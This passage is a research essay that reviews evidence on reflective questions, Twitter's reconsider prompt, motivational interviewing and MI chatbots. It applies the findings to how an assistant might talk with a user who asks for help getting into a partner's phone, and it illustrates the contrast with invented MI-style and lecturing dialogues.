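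Hypothetical questions also risk planting an idea. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* describes how, during the 2000 Republican primaries, callers posing as pollsters asked South Carolina voters how they would feel about John McCain if they learned that he had fathered an illegitimate child. In experiments published in 2001, Fitzsimons and Baba Shiv showed that such questions can damage a candidate even though everyone knows they are hypothetical. Interviews afterwards suggested that participants didn't realise the question had influenced them. Thinking harder about the question strengthened its influence, mainly when the imagined fact was relevant to the decision.

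An assistant would run this risk if it asked someone who already suspects an affair, "What would you do if you found messages from someone else?" More reflection wouldn't necessarily protect them, since they would be reflecting on an invented discovery. Asking what they have noticed so far introduces no new suspicion.

### Suspicion of the questioner

People may respond differently when they think the questioner wants something from them. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, asked marketing students how likely they were to floss, or to eat fatty food, in the coming week. Some saw only the question, while others also saw a note saying it came from a professional body, such as the American Dental Association, or from a trade group with products to sell. A week later, 205 students reported what they had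 done.

| What students saw | Times flossed | Times ate fatty food |
|---|---|---|
| No question about that behaviour | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| Question alone | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Question from a professional body | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Question from a trade group | 1.75 | 3.74 |

The trade group's question about fatty food had no clear effect, and its question about flossing backfired badly. In a separate test, students thought the trade groups' questions were much more obviously an attempt to change their behaviour. These differences are much larger than the pooled estimates and come from small groups of students describing their own habits, so their sizes are not very reliable, but their direction is what reactance would predict.

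In a further experiment, the researchers taught people that such questions can be persuasive, and the effect on behaviour weakened. The question-behaviour effect thus seems to depend partly on people not seeing what the question is for. When a request is borderline, the user will usually see why the assistant is asking. If it has just declined to explain how to get into the phone, the user will probably take its next question as part of the same objection.

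### Reasons people give themselves

Reflective questions have a better theoretical basis in self-persuasion. In *The Power of Self-Persuasion* (1999), the social psychologist Elliot Aronson argued that people change more, and for longer, when they produce the reasons for changing themselves. Those reasons feel like their own conclusions, so they have less to resist than when somebody else makes the argument.

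In an experiment from Aronson's research group, students recorded a talk urging others to use condoms, then recalled times when they had failed to use one themselves. They were more likely to buy condoms afterwards than students who had done only one of these things. This strongly supports the idea, because buying condoms is real behaviour. But recording a talk and recalling one's own lapses takes far more effort than reading a question on a screen.

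Sabine Glock, Barbara Müller and Simone Ritter tested something much closer to a single question in *Warning labels formulated as questions positively influence smoking-related risk perception* (2013). They showed smokers cigarette warnings worded as statements, warnings worded as questions, warnings with pictures, or no warnings. Smokers rated the risks of smoking higher after the questions than after the statements or pictures.

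The questions did better than the statements and pictures, but smokers who saw them rated the risks only about as high as smokers who saw no warning. The statements and pictures seem to have made people defensive, and the questions avoided that without making anyone more worried. The study measured beliefs about risk, not whether anyone smoked less. For an assistant, the result is a reason to prefer a question to a lecture, but it doesn't show that a question is better than saying nothing.

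Users can also persuade themselves to go ahead. If an assistant asks "What do you hope that looking would settle for you?" and the user answers "I'd finally know, and I could stop lying awake", the user has given a reason to open the phone. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing listen for such answers and steer the conversation towards reasons for changing, but an assistant with only one turn cannot follow up.

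In an early experiment with AI, reported in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether the reasons given for statements on divisive subjects supported those statements. Some people received an explanation from an AI system, while others received the explanation turned into a question and had to draw the conclusion themselves. Those who got questions were better at spotting bad logic than those who got explanations or no help.

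In that experiment, the flaw was already identified, so the AI's question could point to it. A person deciding whether to open a partner's phone has seldom made a logical mistake that a question could expose. They may know that looking would be a betrayal and still want to do it. Judging arguments better is also different from behaving better, which Danry's team did not measure.

### Twitter's prompt before posting

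The largest test of asking people to reconsider was a six-week randomised trial on Twitter (now X), reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021). It included 219,052 users who had written a reply that an algorithm judged offensive. Half of them saw a prompt when they tried to post such a reply, and the other half posted without interruption. The prompt showed the reply, asked whether users wanted to review it, and let them post, edit or delete it. Human raters had agreed that 95% of a sample of flagged replies were toxic, so the algorithm was fairly reliable.

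After a prompt, users posted the reply unchanged 69% of the time, edited it 22% of the time and cancelled it 9% of the time. Of 100 edits the researchers examined, 37 made the reply less offensive, three made it more offensive and 60 left it about as offensive as before, often because the user had changed nothing of substance or had only put asterisks in a swear word. So roughly one prompt in six led someone to drop the reply or tone it down.

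Over the six weeks, users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. The difference is smaller than the response to each prompt might suggest because most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day, and the average user in the prompted group got about two in the whole trial. The total number of replies did not fall, so the prompts didn't put people off taking part.

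Both groups were equally likely to write a first flagged reply, as expected, since nobody had yet seen a prompt. In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer users went on to write a second flagged reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. The share who wrote a fifth was 7.5%, compared with 8.6% in the other group, a difference of about one user in a hundred. Some of these users may have become more considerate, while others may have learned which words triggered the prompt.

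Users who went on to write five or more flagged replies cancelled 11% of the replies that triggered their first prompt, the same share as users who wrote only one. With each further prompt, people became more likely to post anyway. This suggests that a question can influence people who misbehave habitually, at least while it is new. If an assistant asked the same reflective question about every borderline request, the question would probably soon lose its effect.

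The trial is the strongest evidence here of what people do after a platform asks them to think again, although Twitter funded it and employed all three researchers. Its participants were about to say something rude in the heat of the moment. Many of them wanted to answer back and could do so without the insult. A person who wants to read a partner's messages has no similarly mild version of the act.

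### The question or the pause

Twitter's prompt asked a question, delayed the post, showed people their own words, offered an easy way to back out and let them know that the platform had noticed. Katsaros and colleagues compared this whole package with no prompt, so their trial can't show which part worked. The same problem applies to the honeypot warnings. In a related criticism, Rodrigues and colleagues argued that nobody should recommend health questionnaires as a way of changing behaviour until researchers have compared them with a simple reminder.

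David Grüning and colleagues separated some of these parts in a 2023 study of one sec, a phone app that interrupts people when they open social media. In an online experiment, they varied a short delay, a message meant to make people deliberate, and a button for backing out. The button reduced use the most and the delay also helped, but the message had no clear effect. Opening social media out of habit is a minor lapse, and their message was not an open question about someone's aims. Even so, a pause and a cancel button might have produced much of Twitter's result, so it would be rash to credit that result to reflection.

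An assistant can't easily create the same pause. Twitter's prompt appeared just as the user was about to press the button. An assistant's question comes earlier, when the phone is somewhere else in the house and the user may not pick it up for hours. If the assistant asks a question and then supplies the method, it delays the help by only a few seconds. If it asks and refuses, the user can still act as soon as an opportunity comes. By then, any effect depends on the user remembering the question, and the question-behaviour effect weakens with time.

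No published experiment appears to have recorded whether people go through with an unethical or impulsive act after an AI assistant asks them an open question. Cox and colleagues came close when they tested polite corrections, but their participants only imagined the situation.

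## How motivational interviewing works

Counsellors who use motivational interviewing (MI) get more than one turn, so they can choose which part of an answer to respond to. They hope to hear change talk, which is what a person says in favour of changing, and try not to strengthen sustain talk, which is what the person says in favour of carrying on. An ambivalent heavy drinker may well say both "I can't risk losing my licence" (change talk) and "A few beers are the only thing that relaxes me" (sustain talk) within a minute.

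### A reaction against confrontation

In the 1960s and 1970s, many American addiction counsellors believed that they had to break down a client's defences before treatment could work. White and Miller (2007), in *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, traced much of this to Synanon, a community for recovering addicts founded in California in 1958. Its members ridiculed and verbally attacked one another in group sessions called the Game. By the mid-1970s, more than 500 American treatment programmes followed Synanon's model. At Hazelden, a treatment centre in Minnesota, a patient sat in a "hot seat" while the group criticised them from a list of 23 items, 22 of them character defects. As late as January 1983, the Wall Street Journal described a medical director telling an executive who denied having a drinking problem to "shut up and listen".

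White and Miller reviewed four decades of research and found several clinical trials that recorded harm from confrontational counselling, but none that showed it worked. Miller had a rival method to promote, but a single successful trial would have disproved their finding.

William Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, found that method partly by accident. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) describes an earlier trial for which he trained nine counsellors to deliver a behavioural treatment for problem drinking. Three supervisors observed the counsellors and ranked them by empathy. The rankings accounted for two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later, far more than the choice of treatment did. After two years, they accounted for a quarter. With only nine counsellors, one or two unusual ones could have produced much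 of the result.

Miller then spent a sabbatical in Bergen, Norway, where a group of young psychologists asked him to show how he would respond to their clients. They kept interrupting his role-plays to ask why he had said what he did. He turned his answers into the 1983 article that introduced MI. He later developed the method with Stephen Rollnick, and they published their first textbook in 1991.

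### The techniques

MI counsellors rely on four kinds of remark and two habits of restraint:

- **Open questions** invite more than a yes or no, as in "What worries you about your drinking?"
- **Affirmations** recognise a strength or an effort, as in "You got through the whole of last week without a drink."
- **Reflections** are statements that give back what the client said or seemed to mean. If a client complains that his wife counts his drinks, the counsellor might say, "She's noticed a change in you."
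- **Summaries** gather up several things the client has said, often with the change talk last.
- **Asking permission** comes before any advice, so that the client can decline it.
- **Resisting the urge to correct** means not pointing out the client's mistake, however obvious it seems. Miller and Rollnick call this urge the righting reflex.

The last habit follows from how MI counsellors understand resistance. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide, describes resistance as an expression of ambivalence rather than a trait of the client. A client who is in two minds about drinking will tend to defend it if the counsellor argues for giving it up, but is free to argue for change if the counsellor doesn't.

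Researchers who code MI sessions count confrontations, warnings and unsolicited advice as inconsistent with MI. By that standard, an assistant that warns the sender of the phone message about the law or calls the plan a betrayal is not using MI. MI offers less guidance on whether to refuse to provide the method the sender wants, because drinkers don't usually ask their counsellor to help them get alcohol.

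Westra and Aviram describe MI as client-centred but directive, since the counsellor, though restrained, has a particular change in mind throughout. That raises an ethical problem when the client hasn't asked for help changing.

### The chain from style to behaviour

Miller and Rose set out a chain of causes by which MI could work:

1. Training makes counsellors more empathic and better at the techniques.
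2. Their style brings out more change talk and less sustain talk.
3. As change talk builds up, clients begin to commit themselves, moving from "I ought to cut down" to "I will cut down".
4. Clients who commit themselves change what they do.

They also proposed that empathy could directly help people change, by making it safe to talk honestly. The idea that talking matters comes from two older theories. Leon Festinger argued that people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour contradicts what they have said, and try to remove the contradiction. Daryl Bem argued that people partly learn what they believe by hearing themselves say it. Both resemble Aronson's account of self-persuasion.

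MI was harder to learn than counsellors thought. After a workshop, clinicians were sure that they had learned it, but recordings showed only modest changes in their practice and no change in how their clients spoke. In a later trial with 140 clinicians, coaching and feedback on recorded sessions made them more skilful, and the clients of those who had received both the workshop and follow-up produced more change talk. A counsellor's own report of using MI is therefore poor evidence that they do. Instructions telling an AI assistant to use MI are also poor evidence that it does, since only the transcripts can show this.

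### From style to talk

The second link has experimental support that predates most research on MI. Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, coded videotapes of therapy sessions. They found that clients became more likely to resist just after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely to after the therapist supported them or made it easier for them to talk.

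One possible explanation was that therapists lecture difficult clients. To test this, therapists in a second study deliberately switched between their usual style and one with more teaching and confronting, then repeated the switch with the same client. Clients resisted more during the teaching and confronting, and less when the therapist returned to the usual style. Differences between clients can't explain this, because the study compared parts of the same client's treatment.

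*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) tested the link by randomly assigning 42 problem drinkers to three groups. Two groups received a two-session check-up on their drinking right away, one in a confrontational style and the other in an MI style, while the third had to wait. The same counsellors delivered both styles, so the results don't depend on one group having more likeable counsellors. Clients in the MI group voiced about twice as much change talk and about half as much resistance as those in the confrontational group.

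Later researchers studied which therapist remarks bring out which patient replies. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* (2020) analysed 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. When the therapist asked about not taking the medication, sustain talk followed 58% of the time and change talk 8%. When a question covered both sides, sustain talk followed 19% of the time and change talk 36%. Affirmations, and remarks stressing that the choice was the patient's, drew a neutral reply about 90% of the time.

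*The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in treatment for substance use. Questions and reflections about changing led to change talk. The other remarks that fit the method preceded change talk 44 times, compared with 43 expected by chance. The topic of a question therefore seems to matter more than how warmly the counsellor speaks. But part of the effect arises because people asked about reasons to stop will usually give some, whether or not they find them convincing.

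*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) is the largest review of the chain. It pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants. In three quarters of the samples, people were not seeking treatment, which makes them a little more like an assistant's users. The figures are correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, 0.1 is conventionally small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

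| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of MI-consistent remarks and amount of change talk | 0.55 |
| Number of MI-consistent remarks and amount of sustain talk | 0.40 |
| Number of MI-inconsistent remarks and amount of sustain talk | 0.16 |
| Share of remarks that were MI-consistent and share of client talk that favoured change | 0.11 |
| Amount of change talk and later risky behaviour | −0.01 |
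| Amount of sustain talk and later risky behaviour | 0.19 |
| Share of client talk that favoured change and later risky behaviour | −0.16 |
| Counsellor's empathy and later risky behaviour | −0.04 |

Counsellors who made more MI-consistent remarks heard more talk both for and against change. This is partly because longer sessions contain more of everything, and partly because MI gives people room to say why they like what they do. Comparing the share of each kind of talk removes the effect of session length, and by that measure counsellors who kept closer to the method shifted the balance only slightly. But nearly all these counsellors were using MI to some degree, so the studies mostly compared better MI with worse MI. The 1993 experiment compared MI with confrontation and found a much bigger difference.

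### From talk to behaviour

In the 1993 experiment, clients cut their drinking by 57% within six weeks and kept to the lower level for a year. The MI style changed what people said, but its overall effect on drinking did not detectably differ from that of the other style. With 42 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Supporters of MI more often cite another result from the same experiment. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65). Clients who resisted more also drank more at follow-up. The researchers did not randomly assign the amount of confrontation within each style, so counsellors may have confronted some clients more because those clients were plainly going to carry on drinking. Confrontation was also the only one of several coded counsellor behaviours that predicted drinking.

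In Magill and colleagues' pooled results, change talk was not related to later behaviour, while sustain talk was associated with worse outcomes. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* (2019), an analysis of counselling trials in Goa, India, also found that drinkers did better when they voiced less sustain talk, and that more change talk made no clear difference. If these relationships are causal, an assistant would achieve more by not provoking users to defend their plans than by getting them to argue against them.

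The relations are weak, though. Sustain talk accounts for about 4% of the variation in later behaviour (the square of the correlation). Multiplying the pooled correlations for the two links (0.11 and −0.16) gives a rough estimate of the effect that closer adherence to MI would have on behaviour through talk, and the result is about −0.02, which is almost zero. Trials can still find that MI changes behaviour, but that effect would need some other explanation.

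Miller's work on motivational interviewing began with a finding about counsellors' empathy, but empathy did not predict behaviour in the pooled studies either. The counsellors averaged 4.3 out of 5 for empathy, so few scored low enough to allow a comparison. Magill and colleagues recommend studying empathy in ordinary clinics, where counsellors vary more.

Randomised comparisons give a better idea of which parts of MI matter. In a New Zealand trial published in 2001, Sellman and colleagues compared a four-session form of MI with counselling that was just as accepting but did not steer clients. Six months later, heavy drinking had fallen further in the MI group. This suggests that steering helps, although it doesn't show that change talk is the reason.

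Some people may also be more sensitive to a counsellor's style than others. In 2005, Karno and Longabaugh found that clients prone to anger and reactance did badly with therapists who behaved in ways inconsistent with MI. A lecture may therefore be riskiest with users who are already annoyed by a refusal.

### Commitment

Miller's team had counted change talk in two studies and found that the count didn't predict outcomes. Paul Amrhein, a psycholinguist, suggested that they were measuring the wrong thing. For *Client Commitment Language During Motivational Interviewing Predicts Drug Use Outcomes* (Amrhein, Miller and colleagues, 2003), he coded videotapes of 84 drug users by what each statement expressed and how strongly. In his system, "I want to cut back" expresses desire and "I'm capable of living without it" expresses ability. Other statements express reasons, need or readiness. Commitment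 is a separate category. On a strength scale from −5 to +5, "I will probably quit" scores 2 and "There is no doubt about it; I will quit" scores 5.

Only the strength of commitment directly predicted drug use. Desire, ability, reasons and need predicted commitment, so they may have influenced drug use through it. The change in commitment during the session mattered more than its level at the start. Some of the people who did best had been using drugs on about 80% of days and moved from a firm commitment to carrying on at the start of the interview to a firm commitment to stopping by the end.

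Among the people who did badly, commitment rose at first, fell while the counsellor went through their test results, recovered, and dropped back to zero at the end, when the counsellor asked them to agree to a plan. People who falsely claimed to have stopped using drugs showed the same pattern. The manual for these sessions, which Miller had written, required counsellors to complete every step in one meeting. He and Rose concluded that the counsellors had pressed on when clients weren't ready.

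This analysis came from a trial in which commitment language predicted who would stop using drugs, but adding MI to drug treatment did not increase the number who stopped overall. Later studies have produced conflicting results about which statements matter. Commitment language predicted outcomes among problem gamblers, and among cocaine users in a different kind of therapy. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* (2014) reports that it did not do so among homeless adolescents, whose statements about wanting to carry on, or being unable to stop, predicted outcomes better.

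The newest test is the closest to a chat with an assistant. Llanes, Amastae and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language*, recruited 150 students who felt ambivalent about their use or non-use of marijuana. Half talked to an interviewer in person, and the other half typed to one in the next room. The students who typed used fewer words than those who spoke, but the amount of change talk was similar once the researchers allowed for length. The strength of commitment did not predict marijuana use two months later in either format. The interviewers deliberately stayed neutral and asked as much about the benefits of marijuana as the drawbacks, so this was not a full test of MI. About a third of the students had never used marijuana, so they could not cut down.

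Even where stated commitment predicts behaviour, saying the words may not cause the change. Miller and Rose remark that chanting "I will change" a hundred times is unlikely to work. They suspect that the person first makes a private decision, and that the words are a sign of it. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* adds that people can produce change talk out of guilt or under pressure, without being willing to change. If an assistant coaxes the sender into typing "I won't look", the sender may not have made that decision. A counsellor can notice a slight shrug, which Amrhein treated as a mark of weaker commitment, but an assistant reading text cannot.

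### The trouble with pros and cons

By 2013, Miller and Rollnick were advising counsellors not to ask ambivalent clients to list pros and cons if the counsellor hoped to see change. They had included the exercise in their first textbook. Benjamin Franklin had recommended it to Joseph Priestley in 1772, with the list written in two columns, and the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann turned it into a formal procedure in the 1970s.

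Their reason follows from the theory. A counsellor who gives equal time to the pros and cons of drinking asks for as much sustain talk as change talk. The client rehearses the advantages of drinking, perhaps including some they hadn't thought of lately, and leaves as ambivalent as before.

A trial published in 2006 by Kate Carey and colleagues supports this. Among 509 heavy-drinking students, MI alone reduced drinking, but MI with a pros-and-cons exercise did no better than the control conditions. The researchers observed that the exercise had reminded students of what they gained from drinking. In an earlier trial with 131 students, the exercise without MI had no effect on drinking, whether done in person or in writing.

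The evidence is mixed. In two small studies, with 30 and 44 participants, the exercise was associated with better outcomes, but neither study had a comparison group. In the smaller study, after the exercise, the interviewer returned only to the student's reasons for drinking less, which is ordinary MI.

In four experiments published in 2012, Gergana Nenkov and Peter Gollwitzer found that considering the arguments for and against pursuing a goal made people less committed to it if they were still deciding. People who had already decided to pursue the goal became more committed, apparently because they defended their choice.

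A drinker's goal is to give up drinking, so losing commitment to it is a setback. The phone case may be the reverse, because the ambivalent user is thinking of starting something. If the goal is to get into the phone, weighing the pros and cons might make that user less keen but a determined user keener. The standard warning against weighing pros and cons comes from studies of existing habits and may not apply to something the user hasn't yet done. It would apply more clearly to someone who checks the phone every week and wonders whether to stop.

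A balanced list still suits decisions in which the helper should not prefer an outcome, such as whether to have children or donate a kidney. OpenAI's advice on breakups concerns a decision of this kind, but an assistant has less reason to be neutral about the phone.

### The phone request as a conversation

In the phone case, change talk is anything the user says in favour of leaving the phone alone, and sustain talk is anything they say in favour of getting into it. The table shows two invented conversations with an ambivalent user, who speaks in the odd-numbered turns. In both, the assistant withholds the method for getting into the phone, so the conversations differ only in style.

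| Turn | In the style of MI (invented) | Lecturing (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I think my partner is having an affair. Can you help me get into their phone?" (*request*) | "I think my partner is having an affair. Can you help me get into their phone?" (*request*) |
| 2 | "I won't help with getting into the phone." (*refusal*) "It sounds as if not knowing is wearing you down." (*reflection*) "What have you noticed?" (*open question*) | "I can't help with that." (*refusal*) "Going through a partner's phone is a betrayal." (*confrontation*) "You should talk to them instead." (*unsolicited advice*) |
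| 3 | "They take calls outside now, and I have to know why." (*sustain talk: need*) "But if they caught me, we'd be finished." (*change talk: reason*) | "I've tried talking." (*counter-argument*) "They lie to me, so I've a right to look." (*sustain talk: reason*) |
| 4 | "You want the truth, and you don't want to lose them by the way you get it." (*reflection of both sides*) "What else bothers you about looking?" (*open question aimed at change talk*) | "Suspicion gives you no such right." (*confrontation*) "You could also be breaking the law." (*warning*) "Don't you think you're making things worse?" (*rhetorical question*) |
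| 5 | "I'd be sneaking about, which is what I'm accusing them of." (*change talk: reason*) "I could ask them straight out." (*change talk: ability*) "They'd only deny it, though." (*sustain talk: reason*) | "I'm not the one having an affair." (*counter-argument*) "Forget it, I'll guess the code." (*sustain talk: commitment*) |
| 6 | "Being straight with people matters to you, even now." (*affirmation*) "So you'd rather ask than sneak, and you're afraid a denial would leave you no further on." (*summary*) "Would you like some ideas for how to raise it?" (*asking permission*) | "I strongly advise you not to." (*unsolicited advice*) "Everyone is entitled to privacy." (*statement of principle*) |

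The user in the table is invented and answers as the theory predicts, so the table illustrates the labels but isn't evidence that either style works. A real user might swear at the gentle reply or take the blunt one seriously. The controlling partner might leave either conversation at the second turn, after learning that this assistant won't supply a method.

The assistant makes its main choice in the MI version at the fourth turn. The user has given a reason to look and a reason not to, and the assistant acknowledges both but asks the user to say more only about the reason not to. If it had asked "What would you gain by looking?", the user would probably have spent the fifth turn listing reasons to get into the phone. The assistant also leaves the user's prediction of a denial unchallenged at the end. If it had corrected the user with "You can't know that", the user would probably have explained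 why the partner can't be trusted.

By the sixth turn the user has said that they could ask, which is a weaker commitment than "I'll ask tonight". An MI counsellor would wait for the stronger statement instead of requesting it, because Amrhein's less successful clients returned to weaker statements when counsellors asked for a plan too soon. If an assistant waits, the user may leave before making the stronger statement.

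## What the trials of motivational interviewing found, with counsellors and with chatbots

Researchers have tested MI most often with drinkers and drug users. They have run fewer trials with people who hurt others, although those trials are closer to the phone request. Trials with chatbots are newer, and most measured how people felt about changing rather than whether they changed.

### Drinking and drug use

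The largest collection of trials is in *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023), by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research. The review pooled 93 randomised trials with 22,776 people, in which counsellors delivered MI individually and face to face. Thirty trials used a single session, and others used as many as nine. Sessions lasted from ten minutes to almost two and a half hours.

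The table gives the SMD for substance use, with the reviewers' certainty in brackets. A positive figure means that the MI group did better.

| MI compared with | Straight afterwards | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 (low) | 0.20 (very low) | 0.12 (low) | 0.12 (very low) |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 (very low) | 0.07 (low) | 0.12 (low) | 0.06 (low) |
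| Assessment and feedback | Not measured | 0.09 (low) | 0.24 (moderate) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 (low) | 0.05 (low) | 0.08 (low) | 0.03 (low) |

Moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate, low certainty means it may be substantially different, and very low certainty means it probably is substantially different. The reviewers rated none of these results as high certainty. They marked results down because findings differed between trials, because many estimates were imprecise, and because they suspected publication bias. They also judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

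The 0.48 effect is the most encouraging in the table but one of the least certain. It comes from six trials with 471 people, with a plausible range from 0.07, which is negligible, to 0.89, which is large. Suppose again that 40 of 100 people in a control group open their partner's phone. An effect of 0.48 would lower that to about 22, and an effect of 0.12 to about 35. Someone deciding about a phone tonight would be doing so soon after the conversation, when the effect is strongest. But the trials measured established habits, and nobody knows whether a single decision responds in the same way.

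"No treatment" is also a weak comparison, because an assistant that doesn't use MI can still warn or advise the user. Usual treatment in these trials was fairly similar to that, as it consisted of telling people their screening results, advising them to stop and giving them educational material. Compared with usual treatment, MI did slightly worse straight afterwards, slightly better in the medium term and no differently at the other two time points. The trials therefore give little reason to expect that drawing out a user's own reasons will change behaviour more than plain advice does.

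MI did no better than other active treatments at any point. These estimates are fairly precise (the short-term range is −0.03 to 0.13), so a large advantage is unlikely unless bias has hidden it. This fits the 1993 drinking experiment, which found no detectable difference between the effects of MI and confrontation on drinking. Perhaps all serious conversations about drinking help to a similar degree, or none helps much.

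MI is supposed to work by strengthening a person's motivation, but people who received it were no readier to change than people who received no treatment (SMD = 0.05). Only five trials made this comparison, and the certainty of the evidence is very low. If MI does reduce drinking, these trials do not show that it does so by making people want to stop.

### When somebody else is harmed

A counsellor can accept a client's choice to keep drinking, because much of the harm falls on the client, but it would be indefensible to accept a man's choice to keep hitting his partner. MI with abusive men is therefore a closer parallel to the phone request than MI with drinkers is, especially in the case of the controlling partner.

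Courts send many of these men to months-long group programmes, and many drop out. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Faraj Santirso and colleagues pooled 12 randomised trials that compared programmes with and without motivational strategies such as MI. Men in the motivational programmes attended more of the sessions and were less likely to drop out. Physical violence, psychological violence and officially recorded reoffending also tended to be lower, but chance could explain each difference.

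Individual trials sometimes look better. In one that Marisol Lila and colleagues published in 2018, 160 Spanish men convicted of partner violence attended either a standard programme or the same programme with an individual motivational plan. Those with a plan reported less physical violence afterwards. But men under court supervision have good reason to say they have stopped, so reports from partners and the police would be stronger evidence.

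In a trial published in 2011, Lyungai Mbilinyi and colleagues advertised for abusive men who also drank heavily or used drugs, and who were neither in treatment nor before the courts. Such men are more like an assistant's users than convicts are. The researchers offered 124 of them either MI-style counselling by telephone or a comparison treatment. The clearest effects were short-term and were on substance use and the men's beliefs about how common such behaviour is. The trial shows that some abusive men will talk to a stranger about their behaviour without a court order. But these men had answered an advertisement about their abuse, whereas the controlling partner has asked for help with a phone.

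Research on other offenders is just as mixed. Mary McMurran's 2009 review found 19 studies of MI with offenders, most about substance misuse. Some reported better attendance, stronger motivation or less offending, but the results varied. One of the more encouraging trials concerned drink-driving, which endangers other people. In 2006, Lynda Stein and colleagues reported that, among teenagers released from custody, those who had received MI there drove less often after drinking than those who had been taught to relax. The benefit was clearest among those with few symptoms of depression.

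The best-supported effect in this research is that motivational interviewing (MI) keeps men in a programme, which is useful if the programme works. An AI assistant has no such programme. It could suggest a helpline for people worried about their own behaviour, and MI might make a user more willing to call, but this is a guess from trials in which the men already had a place in a programme and faced a penalty for leaving.

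Using MI with an abusive person also carries a risk that is absent with a smoker. A reflection such as "It sounds as if not knowing is wearing you down" may help an ambivalent user feel understood, but a controlling partner could hear it as agreement that the other person is to blame. The leader of a six-month programme can notice this and correct it the following week, but an assistant may never hear from the user again.

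### An MI chatbot against another chatbot

Comparing two chatbots that differ only in style is the best way to learn what MI adds to an automated conversation. He, Basar and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, randomly assigned 229 smokers to a chatbot that used MI or to one that confronted them. Both were called Roby and used replies the researchers had written in advance. Each smoker had two short sessions close together.

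The MI version asked open questions, reflected the answers and asked permission before giving information. For example, if someone worried about stained teeth, it replied that they wanted to look and smell good and could see smoking getting in the way of that. The confrontational version expressed concern about how much the person smoked, answered excuses with facts and gave unsolicited advice.

| Average after both sessions | MI | Confrontational |
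|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy (1–5) | 3.59 | 2.94 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.41 |
| Engagement (1–5) | 3.40 | 3.14 |
| Confidence about resisting cigarettes (1–5) | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Intention to quit (0–10) | 6.26 | 5.91 |

People clearly preferred the MI chatbot, but the last two rows hardly differ. In an unplanned comparison, intention to quit rose more between the two sessions with MI (by 0.55 points) than with confrontation (by 0.22). This hints that MI may need time to work. The researchers did not check whether anyone stopped smoking.

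The trial could easily have missed a benefit. The participants came from a university volunteer pool, were 21 on average and smoked about five cigarettes a day, so few were heavily dependent. Many were already thinking about quitting. The confrontation was also mild. One woman who had dreaded being told to quit was relieved by the confrontational version because "it wasn't like that". In interviews, users of the MI version more often valued the chance to reflect, while users of the confrontational version more often valued the facts.

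In an earlier experiment with 153 smokers, some of the same researchers compared an MI chatbot with a neutral one. The two did not differ significantly even in empathy or engagement, and motivation to quit rose with both. So participants in the later trial may have preferred MI partly because they disliked being confronted.

These chatbots had limited, scripted replies. Meyer and Elsweiler (2025) used GPT-4, which writes its own replies, in *LLM-based conversational agents for behaviour change support*. Their preregistered trial covered healthier eating, greener living and procrastination. They concluded that a short conversation with such a chatbot makes people more ready to change, and that motivational interviewing can reduce the risk of harmful replies.

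What the control group received matters a great deal. Meyer and Elsweiler explained in *You tell me* (2024), which describes the data, that people in both groups talked to GPT-4. In the MI group, software classified each message as change talk or sustain talk and chose a suitable technique, which GPT-4 then had to use without giving tips. In the control group, GPT-4 received only the conversation so far and continued it.

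Only the chatbot's middle five turns differed in this way. Everyone got the same scripted opening, which asked what they wanted to change and why, how ready they felt on a scale, and why they had not picked a higher or lower number. The chatbot also asked everyone at the end to name their next step. MI counsellors use all of these questions, so both groups received some MI, and the trial tested the effect of adding more in the middle. It had no group without a conversation, and people who have just spent 20 minutes explaining why they want to change may rate themselves as readier whatever the chatbot says.

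Some participants took the questions as a prompt to find their own answers. Others were annoyed, even though the opening message had told them to expect help with reflection and no advice. When the chatbot asked one of them to name a next step, that person replied, "You tell me." In their later analysis, Meyer and Elsweiler distinguished cooperative, reflective and already well-informed users, and found that these differences in behaviour affected how well the conversation went.

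### Questions with and without reflections

A group at the University of Toronto has come closest to testing what open questions do without the rest of MI. In *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (2023), Brown, Kumar and colleagues tried four versions of a chatbot called MIBot on 349 smokers. The simplest version asked five questions, starting with what the person liked most and least about smoking and ending with the steps they would need to take to change. It replied "Thank you" to every answer. The other three versions used a language model to reflect each answer.

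A week later, people who had received only the questions were 1.0 point more confident that they could quit, on a scale from 0 to 10. With reflections, the gain was 1.2 or 1.3 points. So most of the gain came without the chatbot showing that it had understood the answer. People felt significantly readier to quit only after the most elaborate version, but the number of attempts to quit did not change significantly after any version.

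The researchers did not assign smokers to groups at random, and each group used the chatbot at a different time, so small differences between versions mean little. The study also had no comparison group whose chatbot asked no questions.

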